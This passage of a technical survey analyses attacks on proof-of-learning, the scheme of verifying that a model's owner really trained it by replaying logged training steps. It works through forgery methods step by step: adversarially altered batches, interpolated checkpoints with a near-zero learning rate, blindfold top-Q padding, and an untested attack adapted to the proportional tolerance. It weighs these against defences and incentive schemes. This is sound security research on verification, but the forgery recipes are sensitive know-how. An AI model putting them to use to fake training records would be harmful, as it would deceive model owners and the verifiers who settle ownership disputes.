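They conclude too broadly that a verifier cannot detect the attack by setting a minimum length, because T' can be about as large as the honest number of steps. That holds for the ImageNet subset, where Attack III took less computation than honest training for forgeries of up to 18,000 steps, compared with 20,200 in the honest run. On the CIFAR tasks, the longest forgery that took less computation than honest training had 6,000 steps, which is about 15 epochs and under 8% of the honest run. A verifier who refused CIFAR logs shorter than 20,000 steps would have excluded every success they reported on those tasks, but would also have excluded anyone who had trained the network quickly and honestly.

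Whether the forged log takes less storage than the honest one depends on the length of the forged run, although they report that it was always smaller. The forged log contains far fewer checkpoints, but it must also include the altered images. A forged run of 4,000 steps uses 512,000 images, about ten times the size of the dataset. The attacker cannot overwrite an altered image when it comes up again, because the earlier signature would no longer match. At one byte per pixel value, the altered batches take 1.6 gigabytes, compared with 0.84 for the honest checkpoints. At 1,000 steps, the batches take 0.4 gigabytes, and the forged log is still smaller than the honest one.

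### How much computation a spoofed step takes

Zhang and colleagues count one gradient computation for each update and three for each round of altering the images. With ten rounds, a step of Attack II takes 1 + 3 × 10 = 31 gradient computations, so a forgery with T' steps takes less computation than 78,000 honest steps as long as T' is below about 2,516. The number of rounds is uncertain, because they give it as ten in the text and 20 in the caption of the table with the loss measurements.

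Fang and colleagues calculated a much higher figure. They timed the released code, found that the second derivative took more than 20 times as long as the gradient, and counted the second derivative as 40 forward passes. The gradient adds three, making 43 per round, and interpolating the checkpoint adds one per step, so a step with n rounds takes 43n + 1 forward passes. At n = 10 that is 431 forward passes, or about 144 gradient computations.

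| How the cost is counted | Gradient computations per spoofed step | Break-even on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 10 rounds | 31 | 2,516 steps |
| Zhang and colleagues, 20 rounds | 61 | 1,279 steps |
| Fang and colleagues, 10 rounds | 144 | 543 steps |
| Implied by the measured times | about 20 | 4,000 steps |

The difference determines whether Attack II is a spoof at all. The attack needs at least 1,000 steps on CIFAR-10, and by Fang and colleagues' count even a log that short takes nearly twice the computation of honest training. The measured times contradict this, because a forged log of 4,000 steps took no longer than the honest run. The times are more direct evidence, but they include the honest run's data loading and the saving of 780 checkpoints. If these took a large share of the time, comparing computation alone would favor the attacker less. Some searches may also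 have stopped before the tenth round, which would have reduced the attacker's computation. Either way the saving is modest. At 1,000 steps the forgery took perhaps a quarter of the honest time, and on CIFAR-100 the shortest successful forgery took about three quarters.

For Attack III, Zhang and colleagues divide the estimated computation by k, since the attacker alters k batches at once. This would allow forged logs of up to 251,600 steps at k = 100. However, one gradient over 100 batches covers 12,800 images and takes as much arithmetic as 100 separate gradients. Processing the batches together saves time only if the hardware can hold them all. In the experiments it couldn't, so the batches had to be loaded separately, and the measured limit on CIFAR-10 rose by half, from 4,000 steps to 6,000, rather than a hundredfold.

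### The reply from the designers of proof-of-learning

In May 2022, Fang, Jia and colleagues conceded in *Are adversarial examples against proof-of-learning adversarial?* that the protocol had vulnerabilities, but they disputed the attackers' experiments. They pointed out that the honest logs had reproduction errors about ten times smaller than in the original paper at the same checkpointing interval. They could obtain such small errors only by creating and verifying a log on the same machine. They suspected that the attackers had done so but had not received code to check. Fang and colleagues later ran Attack II using both their own implementation and the released code.

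The suspicion may be right, but larger honest errors would help the attacker, because δ has to exceed them. If the honest error on CIFAR-10 were 0.33 of d_ref instead of 0.033, the tolerance would be about 24, and three or four hops would cover the distance from a random start. Replaying the forgery on a different machine would also add some noise, but with updates this small, the hop between checkpoints should still account for most of the forgery's error.

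A second objection was that the verifier should choose k. Fang and colleagues wrote that letting the attacker choose it misread the original paper, and they reported that the attack failed on CIFAR-100 with k = 10. The original paper is less definite about who sets k. Jia and colleagues made it an input to the prover's logging procedure, called its exact value immaterial for an honest prover, and recommended saving about once per epoch, which is k = 390 in these experiments. The attackers used k = 100, which was already stricter than that recommendation.

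Ownership disputes also raise a practical difficulty. The owner logs the training long before a court appoints a verifier, so a public rule has to set k. Setting k to 10 would increase the ResNet-20 log from 0.84 to 8.4 gigabytes. The objection is sound when a model owner outsources training, because the owner can dictate k in advance.

Fang and colleagues argue that a small k would stop the attack, because it permits a small δ and the gradient cannot shrink indefinitely. Software adds tiny constants to some calculations for numerical stability, so the loss stays above zero even when the network's prediction is perfect. They found that Attack II no longer converged on CIFAR-100 when they reduced both k from 100 and δ from 0.1 (as a fraction of d_ref) by an order of magnitude.

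The lower limit on the gradient cannot be the whole explanation. In the condition h + kηg ≤ δ, dividing k, δ and h by ten leaves the permitted g unchanged. The forger then needs ten times as many intervals, each a tenth as long, so the total number of steps also stays the same. On CIFAR-10 a small k may even help the forger. The honest error at k = 1 is about 0.07, a thirtieth of the error at k = 100, although the interval is a hundred times shorter. With hops half the size of the k = 1 error, a random start would take about 2,000 steps and a rearranged one about 700.

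The failure on CIFAR-100 is still an experimental result, and the range of successful lengths there was already narrow. Fang and colleagues say the attack performed significantly worse on that dataset despite extensive tuning. Yet in the same paper they plot a run of Attack II on CIFAR-100 that passes easily with δ set to 0.008, below the level at which they say it fails. The two runs may have used different values of k, but Fang and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy.

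Fang and colleagues also argue that the attacker should not know the tolerance, because the verifier has no reason to reveal it. But their own threat model gives the attacker both δ and Q. Even without being told the tolerance, the attacker can train honestly for a few intervals, measure the reproduction error, and keep the forgery's error below it.

The blog post's remedy was to publish hashes of the training data instead of the data itself, so that a thief has nothing to alter. That would stop a thief who has no suitable images, but the experiment with two separate halves of CIFAR-10 suggests that other images of the same kind are enough for the attack.

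### A tolerance that changes during training

Zhang and colleagues proposed two countermeasures. One replaces the replay with a cryptographic proof of the whole training run, which they expected to be sound but to require an overwhelming amount of computation. The other keeps the replay but lowers the tolerance δ towards the end of training. In their experiments, replay errors for honest logs were larger early in training and shrank as the network converged, while those for the forged log stayed level.

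They dismissed this defence in one sentence, arguing that the attacker can place the later checkpoints closer together, but they tested neither the defence nor this workaround. Their argument is geometrically correct. If the tolerance for interval i is δ_i and the distance from the starting weights to the stolen ones is D, the attacker can choose a hop shorter than δ_i for every interval whenever the tolerances add up to more than D. Only the sum matters, and moving tolerance from late intervals to early ones does not reduce it.

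The sum does shrink if the verifier tightens the late intervals without loosening the early ones, and then the attacker needs more checkpoints. In Attack II, at 31 gradient computations per step and k = 100, a forgery with about 25 intervals takes as much computation as training. If the attacker starts from rearranged weights about 24 away, those 25 intervals must each cover a distance of roughly 1 on average. If honest errors in the second half of training are small enough for the verifier to bring the average tolerance below that, Attack II can pass only by using more computation than training. The defence might therefore have worked against the attack it was designed for, but only because altering images takes so much computation. A forger who could hold the weights still without that computation could add as many checkpoints as the tolerance required.

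## Spoofing with interpolated checkpoints and a near-zero learning rate

Attack II uses nearly all its computation to alter images so that training hardly moves the weights. The infinitesimal update attack, introduced by Fang and colleagues, achieves the same effect without training or altering images. Each training step multiplies the gradient by the learning rate, and the prover writes the learning rate into the log, so the attacker sets it close to zero.

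### How the attacker builds the log

The attacker draws random starting weights Ŵ_0 from a permitted distribution, so the weights pass the initialisation test. The rest of the attack takes three steps.

1. Draw a straight line from Ŵ_0 to the stolen weights W_T and log evenly spaced points on it as checkpoints. With N intervals, the i-th checkpoint is Ŵ_0 + (i/N)(W_T − Ŵ_0). N has to be large enough that neighbouring checkpoints lie much closer together than δ.
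2. Declare a learning rate so small that k updates stay far below δ, whatever the gradients turn out to be.
3. Fill in everything else, including the training data, with arbitrary values.

The third step removes the main weakness of Zhang and colleagues' attacks, which fail if the verifier already has a clean copy of the dataset. An attacker who has the owner's images can now log them unaltered, and one who has no data can log random numbers. Hashing the data in advance does not help the verifier, because the attacker never has to search for data that fit the checkpoints.

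### Why every interval passes

The condition for Attack II applies here too. With checkpoints a distance h apart and gradients no longer than G, the triangle inequality guarantees that an interval passes if

h + kηG ≤ δ

The attacker makes the learning rate η small, rather than G as in Attack II, and can shrink h as far as needed by logging more checkpoints. The bound holds for every interval, so a verifier who re-runs all of them still finds nothing wrong. Top-Q checking does no better, since all the hops have the same length.

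Hardware noise hardly matters, because the rounding differences arise in computing the gradient, and multiplying the gradient by η shrinks them too. If η is small enough, the updates don't change the weights at all. A four-byte number holds about seven significant digits, so adding 10⁻¹² to a weight of 0.1 leaves 0.1. The replay then returns the checkpoint it started from, and the reproduction error is exactly h.

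In a ResNet-20 example on CIFAR-10, the random start is about one d_ref (71.4) from the stolen weights. A log of 78,000 steps with k = 100 has 780 intervals, so consecutive checkpoints are about 0.0013 d_ref, or 0.09, apart. Fang and colleagues set the tolerance δ to 0.008 d_ref, or 0.57. That leaves 0.48 for the replay to drift over 100 steps, or 0.0048 per step. Ordinary CIFAR-10 batches gave gradients of length about 8, so a learning rate of 0.0006 is low enough. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the interval would still pass if the gradients were 600 times longer.

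The attacker uses a straight line only for convenience. Fang and colleagues point out that any sequence of checkpoints works if consecutive ones are close enough together, so detecting the interpolation would not be a sufficient defence. In this example the attacker could shift every checkpoint off the line by up to about 0.4 in a random direction and stay within the tolerance.

The attacker doesn't need to know δ as long as the hop is shorter than the error of an honest log.

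| Task | k | Intervals | Hop (fraction of d_ref) | Largest honest error (fraction of d_ref) | Honest error ÷ hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 78,000 | 0.000013 | 0.001 | 78 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 780 | 0.0013 | 0.033 | 26 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 780 | 0.0013 | 0.333 | 260 |

The error for k = 1 comes from Jia and colleagues, and the other two come from Zhang and colleagues. In every row, the forged log reproduces better than the honest one, so any single tolerance that accepts the honest prover also accepts the forger. Reducing k doesn't change this. Rejecting the forgery at k = 1 would require cutting the noise in a single step by a factor of about 80, which would mean removing it at its source.

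### What the attack costs and what the experiments measured

The only computation is the interpolation, which takes about one addition per weight for each checkpoint. Fang and colleagues round this up to one forward pass per interval, compared with 300 for honest training at k = 100. The whole forgery then takes 780 forward passes, a third of one percent of the 234,000 needed for honest training. Even that is a large overestimate, because a forward pass on a batch of 128 images uses every weight at least 128 times, while the interpolation uses each weight about once.

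By the same count, Attack II takes 43,100 forward passes per interval with ten rounds of altering the images. Fang and colleagues claim a speedup of more than 40 times in all scenarios. That is the minimum under their count, since even one round for a single step takes 44 forward passes.

A spoof also requires storage. A forged log with 780 checkpoints takes as much space as the honest one, but at δ = 0.008 about 130 checkpoints are enough to cover the distance, and that log is a sixth of the size. If a rule sets a minimum log length, the attacker can log all 780. But such a rule would have stopped Attack II on the CIFAR tasks, where long forgeries took more computation than training.

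The experiments used the original set-up on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with five repetitions. Fang and colleagues assumed the most powerful verifier, one who checks every interval. On both tasks the reproduction error stayed far below 0.008 throughout the log. Attack II also passed, but its errors were larger, by more than a factor of ten on CIFAR-100. The infinitesimal attack still performed better when Fang and colleagues ran Zhang and colleagues' released code instead of their own version.

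A tolerance of 0.008 is so strict that at k = 100 it would reject both honest logs in the table above. The inequality already guarantees that the attack works, so the experiments mainly confirm that nothing else in the verification procedure prevents it.

### Restricting the learning rate

To counter this attack, the verifier could reject learning rates that are too small. Jia and colleagues already require the prover's training algorithms to come from an accepted list, which could also set a permitted range for η.

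A floor on the learning rate would have to be quite high to stop the attack. At k = 100, δ must be at least 2.4 to accept honest CIFAR-10 logs. The hop between interpolated checkpoints uses 0.09 of this, so the replay can drift by 2.3. With gradients of length 8, that much drift allows a learning rate of 0.003 if all 100 updates point the same way. If their directions are unrelated, the drift grows only with the square root of the number of steps, and a rate of 0.03 would still pass. A common schedule for networks like this starts at 0.1 and divides the rate by ten twice, ending at 0.001. A floor high enough to stop the attack would reject the end of that schedule.

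Several settings besides the learning rate can shrink an update. Many trainers use gradient clipping, which scales down any gradient longer than a chosen limit, and a limit near zero would have the same effect as a learning rate near zero. The attacker could also shrink updates without changing any setting, by choosing images that the network already classifies with near certainty or by altering images as in Attack II.

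A verifier might instead require the lengths of all the updates to sum to at least the distance between the first and last checkpoints, as they must in honest training, apart from noise. With η = 10⁻⁶ and gradients of length 8, 78,000 updates cover at most 0.6, far short of the distance of 71.4, so this rule would catch the crude version of the attack. But the rule doesn't check whether the updates move towards the next checkpoint, so the attacker can raise the learning rate until each replayed interval moves the weights by about 2 in some useless direction. The error is then at most 2.1, which is within the tolerance, and the movements add up to 1,560.

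The same weakness affects checks on machine unlearning, where a model's owner must show that they retrained it without certain examples. *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (2024) proves that, for any error tolerance, a small enough learning rate lets the owner forge a valid record of the retraining. If the original training and the forged retraining use the same rate γ, the forgery passes at any tolerance of at least LCγ² + 3Cγ, where L and C are constants that depend on the loss and the data. This bound goes to zero with γ. In an experiment with a small network on handwritten digits, both the average and the largest verification error fell with the learning rate across five values from 0.005 to 0.00005.

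### One tolerance for steps of every size

The flaw is that δ stays the same however far the weights move. If an honest interval moves the weights by ten times δ, a replay that ends within δ of the logged checkpoint must have made nearly the same update as the logged one. In the forged log, both updates are much shorter than δ, so they differ by less than δ even if they are unrelated.

A fixed tolerance effectively lets the prover shift the weights by up to δ in any direction in every interval without failing verification. Jia and colleagues chose a single δ because they modelled the noise as having the same distribution at every step.

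An attacker who isn't trying to steal weights can also use the free displacement. Fang and colleagues describe choosing the data or settings so that the logged update points in a different direction from the replayed update, with the difference still within δ. Repeating this over many intervals leads to final weights that the declared training would not have produced.

A better tolerance would depend on the checkpoint and the training settings. How small could it be? Fang and colleagues fix a required acceptance rate τ, the share of honest steps that the verifier must accept, and prove that a smallest tolerance exists for each checkpoint. They treat the honest update from that checkpoint as a random vector **g** with mean ḡ. They assume that its distribution is absolutely continuous, so that no single point or thin surface has positive probability. Let

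F(r) = P(‖**g** − ḡ‖ ≤ r)

be the probability that an honest update falls within r of the mean. F rises continuously from 0 towards 1 as r grows, so it equals τ at some radius. The radii at which F equals τ form a closed set, which has a smallest member, and any tolerance below it accepts fewer than τ of the honest steps. The proof also works for other distances, including every ℓp norm and the angle-based distance, because it needs only that the boundary of a ball has zero volume.

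The lemma shows that the number exists but does not give its value. If the noise in each of ResNet-20's 270,000 weights were independent and normal with standard deviation σ, the length of the noise vector would be close to √270,000 σ, or about 520σ, and would vary by only about 0.7σ. A verifier who knew the noise distribution could then set the tolerance at 522σ, which would accept 99.9% of honest steps and be less than half a percent above the typical error.

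Nobody has such a noise model for real hardware. The noise depends on the processor, the software library and the weights themselves, and errors in different weights are not independent. The verifier also does not know the mean update ḡ, because one replay gives a single noisy sample. Estimating the mean and the spread would take many replays of each interval on different machines, which would use more computation than the training. For these reasons, Fang and colleagues describe building an optimal check as an open problem.

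A second lemma gives an upper limit on the tolerance. If the false updates also follow some distribution, there is a largest tolerance that accepts no more than a chosen share of them. When this is below the smallest tolerance that honest provers need, no tolerance can meet both requirements. The infinitesimal attack creates this situation when the verifier uses a single δ, which would have to be below 0.0013 to reject the forgery and above 0.033 to accept the honest log. The assumption that false updates follow a distribution is also strong, because an attacker can choose them after learning the rule.

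Setting a separate tolerance for each interval eases the conflict. If an honest trainer used a learning rate near zero, the noise in the updates would also be near zero, and so would the smallest tolerance for those steps.

### A tolerance proportional to the step

Fang and colleagues propose a rule that approximates this without a model of the noise. Let g = W_{t+k} − W_t be the logged update and g' = W'_{t+k} − W_t the replayed one. The verifier accepts the interval only if

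‖g − g'‖ < α · min(‖g‖, ‖g'‖)

The left-hand side is the usual reproduction error, because W_t cancels. The right-hand side replaces the fixed δ with α times the length of the shorter of the two updates. They reason that training succeeds despite the noise, so the noise probably doesn't change the direction of an update much. An update reversed by noise would increase the loss.

The rule limits the angle between the two updates. Drawn from the same point, g and g' form two sides of a triangle whose third side has length ‖g − g'‖. With α = 1, the rule makes this third side strictly shorter than the other two, so the angle opposite it, between g and g', is the smallest of the three. Since the angles sum to 180 degrees, it must be below 60. For other values of α up to 1, the limit is 2·arcsin(α/2), which is about 29 degrees at α = 0.5 and 6 degrees at α = 0.1. The rule also keeps the lengths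 of the two updates within a factor of 1 + α of each other.

Fang and colleagues prove only that a suitable α exists for every angle. Their proof uses only the length of g, which would give a limit of 90 degrees for α = 1. Using the shorter of the two updates lowers the limit to 60 degrees.

The infinitesimal attack fails this check. In the CIFAR-10 example, the logged update has length 0.09. With η = 10⁻⁶, the replayed update has length at most 0.0008, so the tolerance at α = 1 is also at most 0.0008. The error is about 0.09, more than a hundred times too large, and lowering the learning rate only makes the tolerance smaller. In general, the replay has to cover at least 1/(1 + α) of the logged update, or half of it at α = 1, so an attacker can no longer pass with a replay that barely changes the weights.

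The tolerance needs to depend on the replayed update. If it depended only on the logged update, the forged interval at α = 1 would have an error of about 0.09 and a tolerance of 0.09, so a tiny replayed movement in roughly the right direction would be enough to pass. Jia and colleagues' rule of thumb, which sets δ to the average size of a few gradient updates, would have stopped the attack if the verifier had computed that average from the replayed updates of the submitted log. But an attacker could raise that average enough to pass by including a few genuine steps with a high learning rate, so the tolerance has to be set separately for each interval.

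Fang and colleagues tested the rule with α = 1 on the same set-up as before. The reproduction errors of the infinitesimal attack and of Attack II were now consistently above the tolerance, so the verifier would reject both. They also trained a model with a learning rate 100 times smaller than usual, to check that the rule does not reject honest provers who take small steps. The model passed in all five runs.

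### Honest steps with noise as large as the step

The rule has to pass every honest log, and five passes out of five are weak evidence that it does. At 95% confidence, the true pass rate could be as low as 55%. Replays on different machines could also be a harder test, because Fang and colleagues expect the right threshold to depend on the machine and the software library.

Whether honest steps pass depends on the ratio of the noise to the step length. The published errors are fractions of d_ref instead, but the ratio can be estimated for single steps. At a learning rate of 0.1 and a gradient of length 8, one step moves the weights by 0.8. The largest honest error at k = 1 is about 0.07, so the ratio is roughly 0.09, well below 1. At a learning rate of 0.001, the step shrinks to 0.008. The ratio stays at 0.09 if the noise shrinks in proportion, but if the noise stays at 0.07, it is about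 nine times as long as the step and the verifier rejects an honest prover.

In theory the noise should shrink with the learning rate η, since η multiplies the rounding differences in the gradient. The test with the lower learning rate supports this. However, when Jia and colleagues varied the learning rate at k = 12, the reproduction error was much larger at a rate of 1 but hardly differed between rates well below that. The errors at those lower rates may have been too small to tell apart. If the noise does have a lower limit, some honest steps late in training will be smaller than that limit.

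Longer intervals are riskier. Near the end of training, the weights move back and forth around a minimum and the updates tend to cancel, so the net movement over 100 steps can be small while the differences between the two replays keep growing. Zhang and colleagues' honest CIFAR-100 log had an error of 0.333 d_ref at k = 100. An interval with that error passes at α = 1 only if the weights moved more than a third of the distance between two independently trained networks within about a quarter of an epoch. That might happen early in training at a high learning rate, but it can't be assumed. A smaller k would make honest steps more likely to pass, but it would also make the log larger.

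### An attacker who stays within 60 degrees

An attacker who knows the new rule can adapt to it. The replayed update must come from real gradients, which are hard to steer towards the stolen weights, but α = 1 is so permissive that the gradients don't have to point towards those weights at all.

Suppose the attacker's weights are at distance D from W_T, and a genuine update g' is perpendicular to the direction of W_T. The rule lets the attacker log an update g that is turned almost 60 degrees from g' towards W_T, which leaves g only 30 degrees off the target. The attacker chooses the learning rate so that g' has length 0.87D and gives g the same length. The new checkpoint is then D·sin 30°, or half of D, from W_T. With D = 71.4, g and g' both have length 62, and the remaining distance is 36.

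Each repetition halves the distance. After 20 intervals it has fallen by a factor of about a million, to 0.00007. Spread over 270,000 weights, that is less than the rounding error in the two-byte format that Jia and colleagues recommend for storing checkpoints. With a smaller α, each interval multiplies the distance by 1 − α²/2.

| α | Largest angle between the updates | Distance left after one interval | Intervals to cut the distance a millionfold |
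|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60° | 50% | 20 |
| 0.5 | 29° | 87.5% | 104 |
| 0.1 | 6° | 99.5% | about 2,760 |

The attacker can reduce computation by taking one real step per interval and setting the learning rate to zero for the other 99. Each interval then takes about four forward passes, three for the gradient and one for constructing the checkpoint, so a full-length log of 780 intervals would take around 3,100, or 1.3% of honest training. Spreading the distance over that many intervals also makes the first learning rate look normal, at about 0.18. A verifier could require a steady learning rate within each interval, which would force the attacker to compute all 100 gradients. With only 20 intervals, that would still take about 6,000 forward passes, or 2.6% of honest training, but a minimum log length would rule out using so few intervals.

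This is a calculation that nobody seems to have tested as an attack. It assumes that real gradients are roughly perpendicular to the direction of the stolen weights, which is reasonable for unrelated directions in a space of 270,000 dimensions. At α = 1, the attack still makes progress if the gradients point up to 60 degrees past perpendicular, away from the stolen weights. Fang and colleagues found that no update from a single training image brought an attacker's weights closer to the stolen ones. That doesn't contradict the assumption, because a perpendicular update would leave the weights slightly further away.

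A smaller α makes this attack much harder. At α = 0.1 and k = 100, the 780 intervals would leave about 2% of the original distance. But α cannot go below the noise ratio of honest steps, which grows with k. At k = 1, an α of 0.1 might be just large enough for honest provers, but the log then has 78,000 intervals and the attacker needs only 2,760. The claim that the relative tolerance stops all current and past attacks therefore holds for the infinitesimal attack and Attack II, which Fang and colleagues designed or ran before they had the rule. They did not test an attacker who had adapted to the rule, and they say it isn't provably optimal.

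### Later tests of the repair

No later paper appears to have tested the proportional tolerance on honest logs from different hardware or against an attacker who knows the rule. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still lists robustness against adversaries as an unsolved problem for PoL, and suggests that future work assess the claims of Fang and colleagues.

The closest later work, *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), uses a different kind of tolerance. Designed for companies that pay an outside provider to fine-tune a model, it compares gradients instead of weights, because operations such as clipping and scaling can shrink a deviation before it reaches the weights. A near-zero learning rate hides a false step in the same way. *OVIG* also replaces the single distance with a profile of percentiles, so that averaging doesn't hide a large deviation in a few coordinates. Its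 limits come from honest replays on ten types of graphics processor. With fixed training settings, the check wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest cases, and the highest rate after a change of dataset, processor or other settings was 1.1%.

Su and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the limits and, while staying inside them, adds a chosen direction to the gradient to change particular predictions. This is close to the hidden change of direction that Fang and colleagues described. PoL with its fixed distance let some of these attacks through even with a checkpoint at every step, while OVIG stopped all of them, including at 2,000 steps between checkpoints. The designers chose both the attacks and the settings, so an outside test could still find gaps. Such a test could look late in training, because the designers calibrate the limits on a short early run, when honest differences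 are largest, and then reuse them.

OVIG prevents the infinitesimal attack more directly. The model's owner publishes the training settings before the provider starts, so the provider cannot choose a near-zero learning rate. This works whenever someone orders the training in advance. In a dispute over a stolen model, there is no such order, and each party reports its own settings afterwards.

*PoLO* (2025) avoids the problem by not replaying training. It divides training into shards, and the verifier checks that each shard's checkpoint contains a watermark derived from the previous one and that the model is accurate enough. Because the verifier never measures reproduction error, an attacker can't use interpolated checkpoints to exploit a reproduction tolerance. The paper argues this from the design and doesn't test it experimentally. An attacker would instead have to forge the chain of watermarks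 with less computation than training requires.

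## Steering which steps the verifier checks

The attacks on the tolerance pass even if the verifier replays every interval. A tight enough tolerance could stop them, but only in the intervals the verifier replays. Under top-Q checking, those are the Q longest updates of each epoch. The verifier gets the lengths from a log the attacker writes, so the attacker can influence which intervals are replayed.

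### The blindfold top-Q attack

Jia and colleagues foresaw that a few long genuine steps could distract the verifier. Fang and colleagues turned this into a complete forgery, the blindfold top-Q attack. The attacker draws random starting weights that pass the initialisation test and then takes three steps.

1. Place one checkpoint at the start of each epoch, evenly spaced on the straight line from the random weights to the stolen ones.
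2. From each of these checkpoints, run Q·k real training steps with a large learning rate and log the weights every k steps. This gives Q genuine intervals per epoch.
3. Fill the rest of the epoch with evenly spaced checkpoints leading to the start of the next one. Each of these hops has to be shorter than every one of the Q genuine updates.

The verifier sorts the updates by length and replays the Q longest, which are the genuine ones, so it finds only hardware noise. Since nobody replays the filler updates, their reproduction error can be any size. The attack therefore also passes the proportional tolerance, unless the verifier stops using top-Q checking as well.

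Take the ResNet-20 run with k = 10, which has 39 intervals per epoch, and let Q be 5. Each epoch has to bring the weights 71.4/200, or about 0.36, closer to the stolen ones. If the genuine updates have length u, they can carry the weights at most 5u off course, and 34 filler hops have to make up for that. The filler stays shorter than the genuine updates whenever

(5u + 0.36)/34 < u

which holds for any u above 0.012. Ten steps at an ordinary learning rate of 0.1, with gradients of length 8 in unrelated directions, move the weights by about 2.5. The filler hops are then at most 0.38 long, so the learning rate doesn't even have to be unusual. The attack runs out of room when an epoch has few intervals. With k = 100 and Q = 3, a single filler hop would have to undo three genuine updates, and it would probably be the longest of the four.

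Fang and colleagues give the average number of forward passes per interval as 3kQ/s + 1, where s is the number of training steps per epoch. But Q counts intervals, not steps, so the share of genuine intervals is Q divided by the number of intervals per epoch, which is s/k. At k = 10 and Q = 5, the printed formula gives 1.4 forward passes per interval, while the corrected one gives 4.8. The whole forgery then takes 37,800 forward passes, 16% of honest training. Most of that computation goes to the Q·k real steps in each epoch, which are exactly the steps the verifier re-runs. The forger therefore does about as much computation as the verifier, and top-Q checking reduces the work for both.

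Fang and colleagues set Q to 5 on both CIFAR tasks and gave the forged logs five genuine updates per epoch. The verifier selected those five every time and found no false update. If it had checked a sixth, it would have found a false one. The attacker therefore has to know Q, or guess high and do more genuine training. Jia and colleagues suggested that the law might prescribe Q, which would make it public.

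### Why length does not identify the false steps

Checking part of a log gives the same assurance as checking all of it only if the part is what Fang and colleagues call a representative subset. A subset is representative if, whenever all its updates have reproduction errors within their tolerances, all the other updates in the log do too.

They assume that every log has a representative subset smaller than itself. Taken literally, this is trivially true of any log with at least two updates. If an update is false, that update alone is a representative subset, and if none is false, any subset is representative. They treat finding the subset without first replaying every update as an open problem. They argue that a good selection rule would have to consider how updates relate to one another, whereas top-Q checking measures each in isolation.

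An attacker can evade any rule that selects intervals using only the checkpoints and leaves some unchecked. Suppose the attacker starts with an honest log and multiplies the recorded learning rate by ten in an interval that the rule did not select. The checkpoints haven't changed, so the rule selects the same intervals as before, and all of them pass, although the altered interval would fail if checked. The verifier therefore needs to choose intervals in a way the attacker cannot predict.

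### Random checks

In the introduction to the original paper, Jia and colleagues describe a verifier who picks intervals at random and gains confidence with each one.

If a fraction f of the intervals would fail a replay, m random checks find at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − f)^m

In the blindfold log, 34 of the 39 intervals in each epoch are filler, so f is 0.87. One random check exposes the forgery 87% of the time, and three expose it 99.8% of the time. Three checks take 30 training steps, while top-Q checking takes 10,000 and does not detect the forgery.

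The attacker's answer is to have fewer false intervals. For a log of 7,800 intervals, the chances of detection are:

| False intervals | 1 random check | 10 random checks | 200 random checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,800 (blindfold) | 87% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 780 | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 78 | 1% | 10% | 87% |
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.13% | 2.6% |

To find a false interval with 95% probability, the verifier needs about 3/f random checks, where f is the fraction of intervals that are false. That is about 30 checks if the attacker faked a tenth of the log, but if the attacker faked only one interval, the verifier has to check nearly the whole log.

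A forged log can contain just one false interval. In a splice, the forgery that top-Q checking was meant to catch, that interval is the jump from a barely trained network to the stolen one. A spliced log is short, but the attacker can pad it with intervals at a learning rate so close to zero that the weights do not change. The verifier can reproduce these intervals exactly, and the attacker computes no gradients to create them. In a log padded to 7,800 intervals, 200 random checks would miss the jump 97% of the time, while top-Q checking would find it at Q = 1.

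Each method therefore catches forgeries that the other can miss, and a verifier should use both. To evade the top-Q check, the forger has to split the jump into hops shorter than the genuine updates, and each extra hop is another false interval that the random checks might find. With genuine updates of length 2.5, covering a distance of 71.4 takes at least 29 false hops. In that case, 200 random checks catch the forger 53% of the time and 800 catch the forger 96% of the time. The verifier still needs to cap the length of updates. With an enormous learning rate, the genuine updates become so long that about three false hops could cover the distance, and 200 random checks would then catch the forger only 7% of the time.

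The verifier should pick intervals at random only after the prover has published hashes of the checkpoints and can no longer change them. An attacker who knows the choice in advance only has to make those intervals genuine. Deriving the choice from a hash of the log itself would save a round of communication, but the attacker could then alter some irrelevant detail and rehash until only genuine intervals are chosen. For the blindfold log, this takes about 830 million attempts with ten checks, which is feasible because hashing is fast, and more than 10^44 with 50 checks. For a log with a single false interval, the first attempt usually works.

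Random checks can expose a spoofed log only if its false intervals fail when the verifier replays them. Under a fixed tolerance, the interpolated log with a near-zero learning rate has no failing intervals, so no number of checks will expose it.

### Making cheating unprofitable

Another response is to accept that some cheating will go undetected and make it unprofitable. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents such a scheme for blockchains, which are shared ledgers kept by many computers whose operators do not trust one another. In Bitcoin, these computers compete to solve a hash puzzle that has no other use, and the winner adds the next block of records and collects a reward. The scheme would replace the puzzle with the training of a neural network, so that the electricity is used for something useful.

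Their goal is incentive security, which means that honest training earns strictly more on average than any form of cheating. The definition assumes that the prover cares only about the reward minus the cost of computing. This goal is weaker than the original aim of proof-of-learning, which was to detect, with high probability, every forgery that takes less computation than honest training.

The protocol fixes the random choices in advance by using a seed, computed from the previous block and the prover's identity, to set the order of the batches. The prover trains, keeps the checkpoints and publishes only their hashes. The verifier then uses its own secret to pick m intervals at random. The prover sends the weights at both ends of each interval, and the verifier repeats the training between them.

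Let M be the cost of honest training and R the reward. Suppose the prover trains a share ρ of the intervals honestly and fakes the rest at no cost. A check always exposes a fake interval if it lands on one, so the log passes with probability of about ρ^m. If the prover loses p·R when caught, the expected payoff is

u(ρ) = ρ^m R − p(1 − ρ^m)R − ρM

With a training cost of 1 and a reward of 2, the payoffs are as follows.

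| Share trained honestly | 1 check, no penalty | 10 checks, no penalty | 10 checks, penalty of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| 90% | 0.90 | −0.20 | −1.51 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.50 | −2.50 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | −2.00 |

Even one check is enough here to make cheating unprofitable on average. A prover who skips 1% of the work saves 0.01 in computation but has a 1% chance of being caught and losing the reward, which is an expected loss of 0.02.

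Cheating is harder to deter when the reward goes to whoever finishes first, because a prover who fakes half the log is also more likely to win. Zhao and colleagues include this advantage in the payoff and prove how many checks are enough. Without a penalty, that number grows with the logarithm of the number of intervals. If the reward is twice the cost and speed gives no advantage, their bound is 16 checks for 1,000 intervals and 30 for a million. With a penalty comparable to the reward, the number of checks stops growing, but the prover must deposit the penalty beforehand.

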